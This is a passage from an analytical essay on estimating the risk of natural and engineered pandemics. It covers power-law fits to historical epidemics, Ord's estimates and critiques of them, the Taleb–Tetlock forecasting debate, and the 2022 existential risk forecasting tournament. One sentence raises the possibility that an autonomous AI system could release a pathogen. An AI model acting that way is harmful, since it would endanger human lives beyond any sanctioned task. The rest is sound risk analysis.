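If human-caused epidemics had the same exponent, a 0.3% annual probability of 100,000 deaths would imply about 0.001% for a billion. The standard error on the tail parameter is 0.52. Across one standard error either side of the estimate, α goes from 0.47 to 0.91 and the annual probability of a billion deaths from 0.004% to 0.00007%, a nearly sixtyfold range. Cirillo and Taleb checked their result by randomly varying every death toll by up to 20% and by deleting up to seven epidemics at a time, and the tail parameter stayed above 1 in every case. These checks suggest that the result is robust to mistakes in the historical records, but they don't remove the uncertainty that comes from having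 only about 25 epidemics in the tail.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same data and found that a log-normal distribution fits them equally well. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, so very large tolls are possible but the mean is finite. Corral drew 72 random numbers from such a distribution, and they reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of a power law. For the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths, the power law did about as well as the log-normal. Once he included smaller epidemics, the log-normal did significantly better. The power law's fitted exponent, α, was only 0.34 with a minimum of 33,000 deaths and kept rising as he raised the minimum, as expected if the data were log-normal.

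Corral fitted a power law and a log-normal to the same 72 epidemics. Among epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, about one in 24 would pass a billion under the power law and about one in 180 under the log-normal, which is about an eightfold difference. A power law with α at 0.57 would give the same probability as the log-normal, so rejecting the power law doesn't make the risk negligible. The choice of cut-off and exponent matters more here than the argument over whether the mean is infinite.

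An infinite mean can't be literally true in any case, because an epidemic can't kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb handle this by stretching the scale of death tolls:

$$\varphi(Y) = L - H \ln\left(\frac{H-Y}{H-L}\right)$$

Here Y is the death toll, H is the world's population, which they put at 7.7 billion, and L is the smallest toll they count. For small tolls φ(Y) is almost equal to Y, but it goes to infinity as Y approaches H. They fit the power law on the stretched scale and then convert back. This makes the mean toll for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths finite, at 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data.

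With their exponent, this cap lowers the probability of passing a billion deaths by only about 4%, and that of passing five billion by about a quarter. The true curve could fall much faster than that well before the cap. To kill nearly everyone, a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and defeat medical countermeasures, and past epidemics provide no data on how hard that is.

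A billion deaths would be unprecedented, but past epidemics may have killed as large a share of humanity. Cirillo and Taleb list 62.5 million deaths from the Plague of Justinian in 541 and 542, when about 213 million people were alive. That is 29% of the world's population, although their sources range from 25 million to 100 million deaths. The Black Death killed about 35% over 22 years, and may also have killed more than 10% within five years. One or two civilisation-scale events in roughly 2,450 years gives a base rate of 0.04% to 0.08% a year for natural epidemics. This estimate is very rough and comes from societies without modern medicine or air travel.

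### Four centuries of epidemics

Marani and colleagues avoided the problem of the population cap by measuring intensity, which is an epidemic's deaths divided by the world's population and by its duration in years. They collected 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They had both a duration and a death toll for 182 of these, knew another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people, and had only dates for the remaining 105. They stopped at 1945 and left out epidemics that vaccines or drugs had ended because they wanted to know how diseases behave when nobody can treat them.

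The intensities, measured in deaths per person per year, also have a fat tail, with an exponent of 0.71. This exponent can't replace α in the calculation above, because a slow epidemic can kill many people at low intensity.

Their method separates how bad epidemics are from how often they start. They assumed that the distribution of intensity stayed the same over the centuries, but the number of epidemics a year varied ninefold. If P(i) is the chance that one epidemic stays below intensity i, the chance that all n epidemics in a year do so is P(i)ⁿ. Averaging this over the twenty years from 2000 to 2019 gives the present chance of at least one epidemic that exceeds i:

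$$H_1(i) = 1 - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} P(i)^{n_j}$$

The 1918 influenza killed an estimated 5.7 people per thousand per year. The estimated annual chance of an epidemic at least that intense was about 1.1% around 1918, or once in 91 years. If epidemics start as often as they did between 2000 and 2019, the chance is 0.25% a year, or once in 400 years. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which some researchers think is possible in the coming decades, the interval would shorten to 127 years.

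Marani and colleagues' best-known figure is a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like Covid-19 in one's lifetime. It assumes a lifetime of 100 years, and that Covid-19 would have killed eight times as many people if governments and the public had done nothing. They estimate that a pandemic of that greater, hypothetical intensity comes once in 209 years. For Covid-19's actual intensity, they estimate once in 59 years, which gives a lifetime chance of 82%. Both figures are legitimate, but they are for pandemics of different intensity.

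The 95% interval around their 400-year estimate is 332 to 489 years. It comes from varying each historical intensity at random by up to 50%, so it doesn't include the possibility that the shape of the distribution has changed since 1945. *Pandemic risk*, an article on the expected losses from influenza, cites an estimate from a model built for the insurance industry that the risk of an influenza outbreak on the scale of 1918 is 0.5% to 1.0% a year. That is two to four times the estimate from Marani and colleagues and well outside their interval, even though it counts only influenza. Such models are an alternative to fitting a curve, and *Global health 2050* describes one that simulates tens of thousands of possible respiratory pandemics from historical and biological data.

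A single event can also dominate the historical record. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* criticises an estimate of 3.3 million deaths a year from outbreaks since 1918, because including the 1918 influenza raised the average almost tenfold and that influenza struck before doctors had antibiotics. The second objection also applies to reading today's risk directly from a curve fitted to untreated epidemics.

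If we extend the curve anyway, with an exponent of 0.71, the chance of an epidemic that kills 10% of humanity in a single year is about 0.03% a year. Such an epidemic would be 17.5 times as intense as the 1918 influenza. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimate that a pandemic that kills most of humanity comes at least once every 12,000 years, assuming a vaccine takes a year. The main text of the journal article leaves this figure out. That seems wise, because the 1918 influenza was the most intense event in their data and any estimate beyond it is a guess about the curve.

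All of this evidence comes from natural epidemics and may not carry over to engineered ones. Natural selection often trades off how severely a disease harms its host against how well it spreads, which makes the worst combinations unlikely. Someone who deliberately altered a pathogen would not be under that constraint, so the engineered tail could be fatter. It could also be thinner, since an altered pathogen might spread poorly outside the laboratory, whereas every natural epidemic in the data came from a pathogen that could spread among people. The number of epidemics a year doesn't carry over at all, because it depends on contact with animals, crowding and travel for natural epidemics, and on human intentions and mistakes for engineered ones.

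### Three routes to an extinction estimate

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie examined whether preventing human extinction from biological weapons would be worth the money. They had no past cases to count, so they made estimates in three separate ways and called the results first guesses.

In an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, compared with 0.05% for a natural one. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* also reports that the median estimates for a pandemic killing more than a billion people were 10% for an engineered one and 5% for a natural one. Together, these medians imply that one in five engineered pandemics that killed more than a billion people would kill everyone, compared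 with one in 100 natural ones.

The second estimate started from laboratory accidents. In a risk assessment, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific had put the annual chance of a global pandemic from US research on potentially pandemic pathogens at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that the United States does a quarter of such research. This gave 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that one in 10,000 of these pandemics would end in extinction or permanent collapse, a figure they described as "somewhat arbitrary".

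The third method used a power law. Earlier research had put the exponent for chemical and biological terrorism at about 0.5. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and calculated the share that would kill more than five billion people as (5 billion)^(−0.5), or 0.0014%. They then assumed that a tenth of those attacks would lead to extinction. For war, they used an exponent of 0.41 and assumed that a new war would start every two years and that biological weapons would cause a tenth of the most extreme cases.

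| Route | Approximate chance of extinction per year |
|---|---|
| 2008 survey, spread evenly to 2100 | 1 in 4,600 |
| Laboratory research | 1 in 60 million to 1 in 1.25 million |
| Power law for terrorism | 1 in 700,000 |
| Power law for war | 1 in 2 million |

The last three rows are fairly close together, but this doesn't mean they confirm each other, because each contains an invented factor, one in 10,000 or one in ten, that could easily have been ten times higher or lower. The terrorism estimate also extends a curve from one death to five billion, and over that range, adding 0.1 to the exponent makes the answer nine times smaller.

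The assumed rate of one attack a year also doesn't fit the formula. The formula gives the share of *fatal* attacks that exceed a certain size, but most of the incidents counted in the yearly rate killed nobody. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that only one of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 caused deaths, and that 24 biocrimes together caused one death. If we count only fatal attacks, the rate falls to about one every twenty years and the estimate falls twentyfold.

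Millett and Snyder-Beattie were aware that the historical models' estimates could also be too low. The data come from a period when few people could make advanced biological weapons, and the models cannot represent a future in which many can. They chose to leave that possibility out because any figure for it would be much more contentious.

### The fossil record and Ord's one in thirty

Humanity's long survival is evidence about the risk of natural extinction that doesn't depend on the shape of a distribution's tail. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) start from the at least 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed and assume a constant yearly risk of natural extinction. If that risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so they rule out anything higher. At 1 in 87,000,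 the chance would be one in ten, so they consider the true rate likely to be lower than that. If the two-million-year record of the whole genus *Homo* counts, the likely limit becomes 1 in 870,000.

One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation, so we might see a long history of survival however dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that in a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science before dying out would mostly have done so quickly, and so would see a short history. In their simplest model of this bias, the limits change by less than a factor of two. Their argument fails only if developing science takes a nearly fixed time, close to the whole 200,000 years, which they find implausible.

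This is good evidence against frequent natural extinction, but it provides little evidence about the chance of a civilisation-scale event, because humanity could have lost a tenth of its members many times without going extinct. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't apply to engineered pandemics, since our ancestors never faced any.

Toby Ord, a philosopher and one of the three, estimated in his book *The Precipice* that the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century is 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. He defines existential catastrophe as extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. He argued from the fossil record that a natural pandemic is very unlikely to cause extinction, so most of the natural risk must come from permanent collapse. For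 engineered pandemics, he pointed to rapid progress in biotechnology, escapes from high-security laboratories, the Soviet weapons programme, and the growing number of people with access to powerful techniques.

Ord's estimate of one in 30 per century is about 0.034% a year if the risk is constant. That is over 200 times Millett and Snyder-Beattie's terrorism estimate and about a ninth of the surveyed experts' 0.3% for a large human-caused epidemic. If both Ord's figure and the experts' were right today, one in nine such epidemics would end civilisation for good. A power law would need an exponent of about 0.2 to produce that proportion, far below any of the fitted values. Ord's estimate makes more sense as a claim that the hazard will rise greatly during the century, which would have to be supported by evidence about future technology.

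In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that Ord provides no such evidence. He says laboratory escapes show that accidents could cause something like the 1918 influenza, but that nobody thinks a pandemic of that size has a 1 in 30 chance of ending civilisation. The Soviet programme employed thousands of scientists, but an expert he quotes concluded that it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord suggested that states might build a pathogen to serve as a deterrent by threatening all of humanity. Thorstad replies that they already have nuclear weapons for that, and that the idea needs more than a sentence of support. Ord, like Millett and Snyder-Beattie, says that the Aum Shinrikyo cult wanted to destroy humanity, which Thorstad also denies.

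Thorstad also objects to the natural estimate. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in the regions it struck, and civilisation there recovered. He doubts that even one of 10,000 repetitions of Covid-19 would be an existential catastrophe.

One reader replied beneath his essay that the right thought experiment is 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them far deadlier than Covid-19. This seems correct, and it is the same point about fat tails found throughout the work on past epidemics. Another replied that Ord's estimate runs to 2100, and that amateur biology might be much more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023, so we shouldn't expect empirical evidence of the danger yet. This explains why the evidence is missing, but it doesn't support 1 in 30 over 1 in 300 or 1 in 3,000. Thorstad also doesn't derive a lower number, though he shows that Ord's is poorly supported,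 which is a reason to put little weight on it.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Thorstad remarks that the probability of some catastrophes could be as low as one in ten billion, or far lower still. An earlier paper by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explains why we should hesitate to believe any argument that produces such a number. Suppose that X is the catastrophe and A means "the argument is sound". A risk assessment gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if its own reasoning is correct. The probability that we want is

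$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, we still think the catastrophe is unlikely, with a chance of 1 in 1,000. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The overall chance is therefore about a thousand times higher than the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

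The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly in rounding and transcription. Ord and colleagues suggest estimating P(A) more carefully by asking separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly, and whether the calculations are correct.

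Correcting an error in the report's estimate of one in a billion will nearly always raise it, because there is very little room below. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary probabilities, an error could just as well have made the estimate too high. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion would help, since both arguments would have to be flawed for the conclusion to lose its support.

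The weak point of the rule is P(X|not A), the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the final answer would be two in a billion, 500 times lower than before. We can't determine from the report which value to use. The rule is a good reason not to take a tiny number at face value, but the number that replaces it is mostly a judgment about how dangerous the world is when we don't have a sound argument.

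High estimates are much less sensitive to error than tiny ones, which doubt can multiply by a thousand. Suppose Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is right if his reasoning is sound. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the reasoning is worthless would still only halve the estimate, to 1 in 60. The first thing to settle is therefore Thorstad's question of whether any argument for 1 in 30 deserves even a 50% chance of being sound.

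### Taleb against the forecasters

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argue that forecasting a single number for something like pandemic deaths violates probability theory. A forecast of the mean makes sense only if averages settle down as data accumulate. With a tail exponent of 1 or less they never settle, and with one slightly above 1 they settle too slowly to be useful. At an exponent of about 1.13, it takes 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the mean as precisely as 30 observations from a bell curve would.

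They also explain that epidemics behave this way because of exponential growth. The death toll depends exponentially on the growth rate, so a small error in the rate produces a very large error in the toll. If the growth rate follows an exponential distribution, the toll follows a power law.

This is a convincing case against predicting a death toll, but most biosecurity forecasts give the probability that a toll will pass some threshold. Taleb and colleagues accept that people can estimate and score these probabilities, but they consider them useless for managing risk, because a probability lies between 0 and 1 while the harm beyond the threshold has almost no limit. They call forecasting tournaments, which score yes-or-no questions, the "superforecasting" masquerade. They would rather study the tail directly, as Dutch engineers do when they build dykes for extreme sea levels. When an activity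 carries a risk that could spread through the whole system, they want evidence of no harm before it goes ahead.

The two power laws at the start of this section support part of Taleb and colleagues' complaint. Both give a 0.3% annual chance of a large epidemic, but the average epidemic kills 56 million people in one case and 1.2 million in the other, and a planner needs that average more than the 0.3%. The epidemic record doesn't support their other claim, that the tail exponent can be learned quickly from data. Cirillo and Taleb's own standard error allows a wide range of exponents, and Corral found that his estimate of the exponent changed with the cut-off.

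In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, and his colleagues Lu and Mellers reply that Taleb misunderstood the purpose of that research. They say they wanted to help intelligence analysts answer questions that events would soon settle, such as whether a government would fall within the year, and never set out to measure tails. Across more than 400 questions over four years, their forecasters' average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than their competitors'.

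They think better forecasts would allow the same caution with fewer false alarms, and illustrate this with curves loosely based on tournament results. To catch 84% of real threats, superforecasters would raise false alarms in 50% of cases without a threat, compared with 67% for ordinary forecasters. They think Taleb's real disagreement is about how many false alarms to tolerate, which is a question for policymakers.

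Tetlock and colleagues' best argument is that precaution also requires judgments about probability. Taleb and colleagues admit that some claims about risk are frivolous, and dismissing a claim as frivolous means judging it very improbable. Without such judgments, Tetlock and colleagues argue, anyone with a worst-case story could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb's restriction to risks that multiply and spread through a whole system excludes many cases, but every story about an engineered pandemic meets that condition, so it can't separate the plausible ones from the rest.

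Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods will probably help less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows at what point they stop helping. The experts who wrote the tournament questions judged the events in them to be 10% to 90% likely. An epidemic with a 0.3% annual chance is far below that range, and a civilisation-scale one is even further below it. Tetlock was by then helping to launch studies that would ask both superforecasters and subject experts for probabilities of existential risks.

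## The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and pathogens, in some cases as far ahead as 2100. By the end, the biorisk experts' median probability of human extinction from an engineered pathogen was a hundred times the superforecasters', a wider gap than at the start.

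### Four months of forecasting and argument

Participants first made their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons. The organisers then grouped them into teams, and each team produced a joint forecast and a shared page with the strongest case for it, the case for higher and lower numbers, and the main disagreements. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

The Forecasting Research Institute could not pay participants in 2022 for being right about 2100, so, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it offered bonuses to those who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The hope, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), was that predicting someone's forecast would require understanding their position. Among superforecasters, the fifth who predicted others' forecasts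 best put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, and the fifth who predicted them worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that the people who best understood their opponents' arguments gave the lower estimates.

Another possible explanation is that participants simply assumed others thought as they did. Since most gave low probabilities, someone who gave 0.4% would then predict the group's forecasts quite well, and someone who gave 30% would be far off, even if neither had understood anybody's arguments. Consistent with this, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were.

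The debate hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence impartially, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no outcome is likely to embarrass them soon. The format may also have contributed. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting more than a week for feedback from mostly anonymous teammates. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

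The organisers did not let participants debate how a pathogen might kill 10% of humanity or cause extinction. They worried that discussion and written reasoning might produce information that would help someone cause such a catastrophe. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for tournaments of this kind, had already devoted a section to managing such hazards. Participants forecast these two risks only in private surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons. The precaution was sensible, but it means nobody can examine the arguments behind the largest disagreement about biology.

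### The biological forecasts

The medians below come from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, which Williams wrote with the institute. An "engineered" pathogen is one that has been genetically modified, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people survive. The figures for 1% of humanity come from the main tournament, and the rest from the survey after it.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
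|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen kills more than 1% within five years | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% within five years | 1% | 0.85% |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

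The two groups were less than a factor of four apart on a civilisation-scale event of either kind. Most of their disagreement was about more severe outcomes. In the superforecasters' medians, an engineered epidemic that kills 10% of humanity is five times less likely than one that kills 1%, and extinction is another 80 times less likely. In the experts' medians, each step reduces the probability only about threefold. The experts apparently saw few additional obstacles between killing a tenth of humanity and killing nearly everyone. Perhaps they were thinking mainly of attackers who set out to cause extinction, but this is a guess, because we do not have their written reasons.

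We also can't tell whether other experts would agree. Fourteen biorisk experts completed the first survey but only seven completed the last, so the 1% is the middle of seven answers. Even if the seven were a random sample of a larger group, the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest answer would be only an 87.5% confidence interval for that group's median. Reaching 95% would require the full range of answers.

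They were also not a random sample. Eight of the original fourteen were graduate students, and the institute had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk and through a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Williams expected them to be more worried about catastrophe than, for example, attendees of a conference on global health security.

The superforecasters' figure has a different weakness, which is that it wasn't very stable. Their median for extinction from an engineered pathogen fell roughly tenfold in the four months between the first survey and the final one, which 73 of them completed. Dropouts don't explain the fall, because it also appears among the people who answered both times. The superforecasters may have learned something relevant from the rest of the tournament, but nobody debated this question.

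For natural epidemics that kill more than 1% of humanity, most teams started from a historical base rate of about 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which would give a risk of 20% to 24% by 2100. They disagreed about how many centuries to count and how far to trust the old records. The final medians of 3.63% and 8.14% were far below that range, mostly because participants expected vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance to keep working. One team added that many of the worst epidemics began when an existing disease reached people with no immunity, as smallpox did in the Americas, and that in a connected world, that many deaths would probably require a new human disease. Other participants worried that travel, ageing populations and changing land use would make epidemics worse.

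Forecasters had almost no past cases of engineered pathogens to count, so they argued about ability and motive. Most teams thought technology would enable more people to make a dangerous pathogen, but they disagreed about how hard it would remain to make one that was both deadly and contagious. Many doubted that anyone would want such a weapon, because it can't be aimed and other weapons are easier to use. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might value it as a deterrent, or that someone might want to kill indiscriminately.

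Participants who gave high estimates for pathogens also tended to give high estimates for AI and nuclear weapons. This suggests that participants disagreed partly about how fragile the world is in general, and that evidence about biology would do little to settle that disagreement.

### Three attacks, but no large ones

The experts' answers about bioweapons don't fit well with their answers about catastrophe. They expected 3.4 attacks that kill more than 1,000 people by 2050, two by non-state groups and 1.4 by states, while the superforecasters expected one of each. Yet for attacks that kill more than 100,000 people, the median expert forecast was zero for both states and non-state groups, while the superforecasters gave 0.15 and 0.038, respectively.

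The superforecasters' estimates resemble the power laws fitted to past terrorism. They imply that about one in eleven attacks that kill more than 1,000 people would kill more than 100,000, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.5. With the same exponent, the 3.4 attacks the experts expected would imply about 0.34 that kill more than 100,000. The experts seem to have assumed a thin tail for bioweapon deaths when forecasting attacks, but a very fat one when forecasting extinction.

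Williams offers two explanations. The experts may not have connected their overall estimates to their estimates for particular causes. Or they may have been thinking of causes the questions did not cover, such as the release of a pathogen by an AI system that acts on its own and does not count as a non-state actor.

The different deadlines could explain part of the discrepancy if the experts expected most of the danger to come after 2050, but could explain all of it only if they expected nearly all of the danger to come then. At a constant yearly rate, their 10.25% forecast for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity implies about a 4% chance by 2050, and such an epidemic would kill some 80 million people. Accidents could also explain the discrepancy, because an engineered pathogen that escapes from a laboratory is not a bioweapon attack. However, the experts expected slightly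 fewer deadly laboratory escapes by 2050 than the superforecasters did (0.5 against 0.68), so they would have had to think that a few of these escapes would kill enormous numbers of people.

How people answer such questions may matter more than any of this. Someone who sees a 10% chance of one large attack expects 0.1 attacks on average, but may well write "0" when asked how many there will be, because it is the most likely number. A median of zero shows only that at least half of the respondents answered zero. Because 11 of the 14 biology questions were optional, the medians for different questions may also come from different experts. I would not read the zero as a considered judgment that large attacks won't happen.

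The questions about laboratory escapes improved on the Rees–Pinker bet by providing for outbreaks of disputed origin. A panel of experts will estimate the probability that such an outbreak came from a laboratory, and a 30% probability will count as 0.3 of an event. Forecasters can then receive a score even if nobody ever establishes the cause.

### What the first 38 answers showed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports participants' accuracy on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. Superforecasters and these experts both did much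 better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of participants.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. Experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes on three AI benchmarks and the timing of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while superforecasters had given 9.7%. Superforecasters had put the chance of a gold-medal performance by July 2025 at 2.3%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

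Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation.

The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. For example, suppose 20 independent events each have a true probability of 5%. There is a 36% chance that none of them happens, in which case a rule that always says "never" gets a perfect Brier score and beats a forecaster who knew every probability exactly. If one event happens, that forecaster wins narrowly, with a total score of 0.95 against 1.00 (lower is better).

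An average score also doesn't show where a rule fails. The no-change rule must have been badly wrong about the AI benchmarks, because scores rose much faster than even the experts expected, but it makes up for this on questions where little happened. For someone worried about a sudden increase in danger, the few questions on which the world changed are more informative than the rest.

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI, but this is only a weak reason to trust them more in general. The outcomes of the four AI questions favour the experts' view by only two or three to one if the questions are treated as one. Treating them as independent would raise that to about 65 to one, but the same rapid progress in language models contributed to all four outcomes. The people who did better were experts on AI, so their success is hardly a reason to believe seven biorisk experts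 about extinction. It matters more for forecasts that depend on how quickly AI will improve.

The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. But for every long-term risk it examined, it found a correlation close to zero between participants' accuracy and their views. This doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant to long-term judgment, because the tournament could have missed a modest relationship. Participants differed little in accuracy, and there were only 38 questions. Still, the results don't support a claim that either the optimists or the pessimists are better forecasters.

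Short-term questions can help only if the two sides expect different answers. Avital Morris points out in the institute's plans for future research that experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future while disagreeing strongly about existential risk. The institute later looked for better questions in a study of 22 people, half of whom it classed as concerned about AI and half as sceptical. Its research director said in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the concerned group put the risk of extinction from AI at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. The best question that would be answered by 2030 was expected to close only about one percentage point of that gap.

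Even the final outcome may be weak evidence of which group forecast pathogen risk better. If no engineered pathogen kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, the odds that the superforecasters' estimate was the better one will rise by only about 2%.

### What a very small probability means

Karger said in the same interview that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. He still thought they were worth recording, because people who discuss policy on these risks rarely state the probabilities they assume.

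Part of the difficulty is that the scale ends at zero. Someone who believes the probability is 0.01% can overshoot by many percentage points but can undershoot by only a hundredth of one, so careless errors push the average up. Han and Budescu call this an end-of-scale effect. They also describe a tendency for people to move their answers towards the middle when they feel they are missing information, as everyone is with extinction. Rounding adds an error in either direction, because a person who thinks in whole percentages must choose between 0% and 1%, neither of which is close to 0.01%.

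A common correction for forecasts that are too close to the middle is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

where p is the stated probability and γ sets the strength of the correction. If γ is above 1, the formula moves probabilities towards 0 or 1. Han and Budescu report that a study of more than 2,000 geopolitical forecasters found the best value to be above 1 in most of its analyses. With γ at 2, the experts' 1% for extinction becomes 0.01%, exactly where the superforecasters were. So the entire hundredfold disagreement could come from a difference in how the two groups use the bottom of the scale. It could also be real, and there are no past extinctions from which to estimate γ.

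The format of the question can matter even more. When the institute surveyed the public, people who gave their answers as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. In the discussion under the institute's announcement, one commenter suggested that people associate percentages with everyday uncertainties, such as elections, and odds with lotteries. Another suspected that examples of very unlikely events had lowered the answers. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the effect was likely smaller for experts, who already had views on the subject, and for superforecasters, who were more fluent with probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change estimates by a factor of a thousand. Until someone repeats the experiment on experts and superforecasters,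 we don't know how much the format affected their respective estimates of 1% and 0.01%.

Morris describes a related problem, which is that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but give it too much weight once a researcher asks them to think about it. Some advocates of precaution conclude that if forecasters can't distinguish 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the lower figure as if it were the higher one. A reader objected that most of these errors are probably overestimates, since people who have no feel for one in a hundred million will say 0.001% to mean "almost impossible". If so, the precautionary rule would exaggerate the risk further.

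The method used to combine the answers can also change the result several times over. For example, the made-up estimates 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 20% have a median of 1% and a mean of 4.1%. If the most worried person changes 20% to 2.5%, the mean falls to 1.6% and the median stays the same. If the least worried person drops out, the median rises to 1.5%.

The institute reports medians, which limit the influence of a few careless or extreme answers, but also of a well-informed minority. If each of the seven people is equally likely to be right, the probability to act on is the mean, because a one-in-seven chance that the risk is 20% adds almost three percentage points. The same applies to the tournament's two groups. Someone who gives the superforecasters a 90% chance of being right, and the experts 10%, should put the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen at about 0.11%.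 That is eleven times the superforecasters' figure, and most of it comes from the view this person thinks is unlikely. Ord and colleagues found a similar effect in arguments that might be flawed, where the small chance of a flaw can account for most of the estimated risk.

A compromise is to average the logarithms of the odds, which keeps extreme answers but gives them less influence than the mean does. Han and Budescu cite a comparison on geopolitical questions in which the most accurate method first corrected each person's forecast and then averaged the log odds. For the seven estimates above, averaging the log odds gives about 0.7%, which is lower than the median because the 0.01% estimate is an outlier on this scale too. A method that works for elections and ceasefires may not work for events a thousand times rarer.

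The Forecasting Research Institute has planned experiments on how to forecast low-probability events. Morris proposed checking whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and testing their accuracy in simulated worlds where researchers know the true answer. Another idea was to ask people whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning, instead of asking for a number. In 2025, the institute listed methods for low-probability forecasts among its forthcoming work, and no results appear to be public.

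## The falling price of DNA as a measure of threat

Most teams in the 2022 tournament expected technology to put dangerous biology within reach of more people. For two decades, the usual evidence for this has been a chart showing the prices of reading DNA (sequencing) and having it made to order (synthesis), both of which have fallen enormously since 1990. These falling prices have increased the danger only if price was what held attackers back.

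### Carlson's curves

Robert Carlson, a biotechnology analyst, began collecting the figures in 2000 to forecast where the industry was going. In *DNA Synthesis Cost Data*, Carlson (2022) recalls phoning people for rough estimates and searching journal articles for numbers. When he submitted the paper he published in 2003, one reviewer was "unaware of any data suggesting that sequencing is improving exponentially". The writer Stewart Brand began calling the charts Carlson Curves, and a 2006 article in *The Economist* popularized the name.

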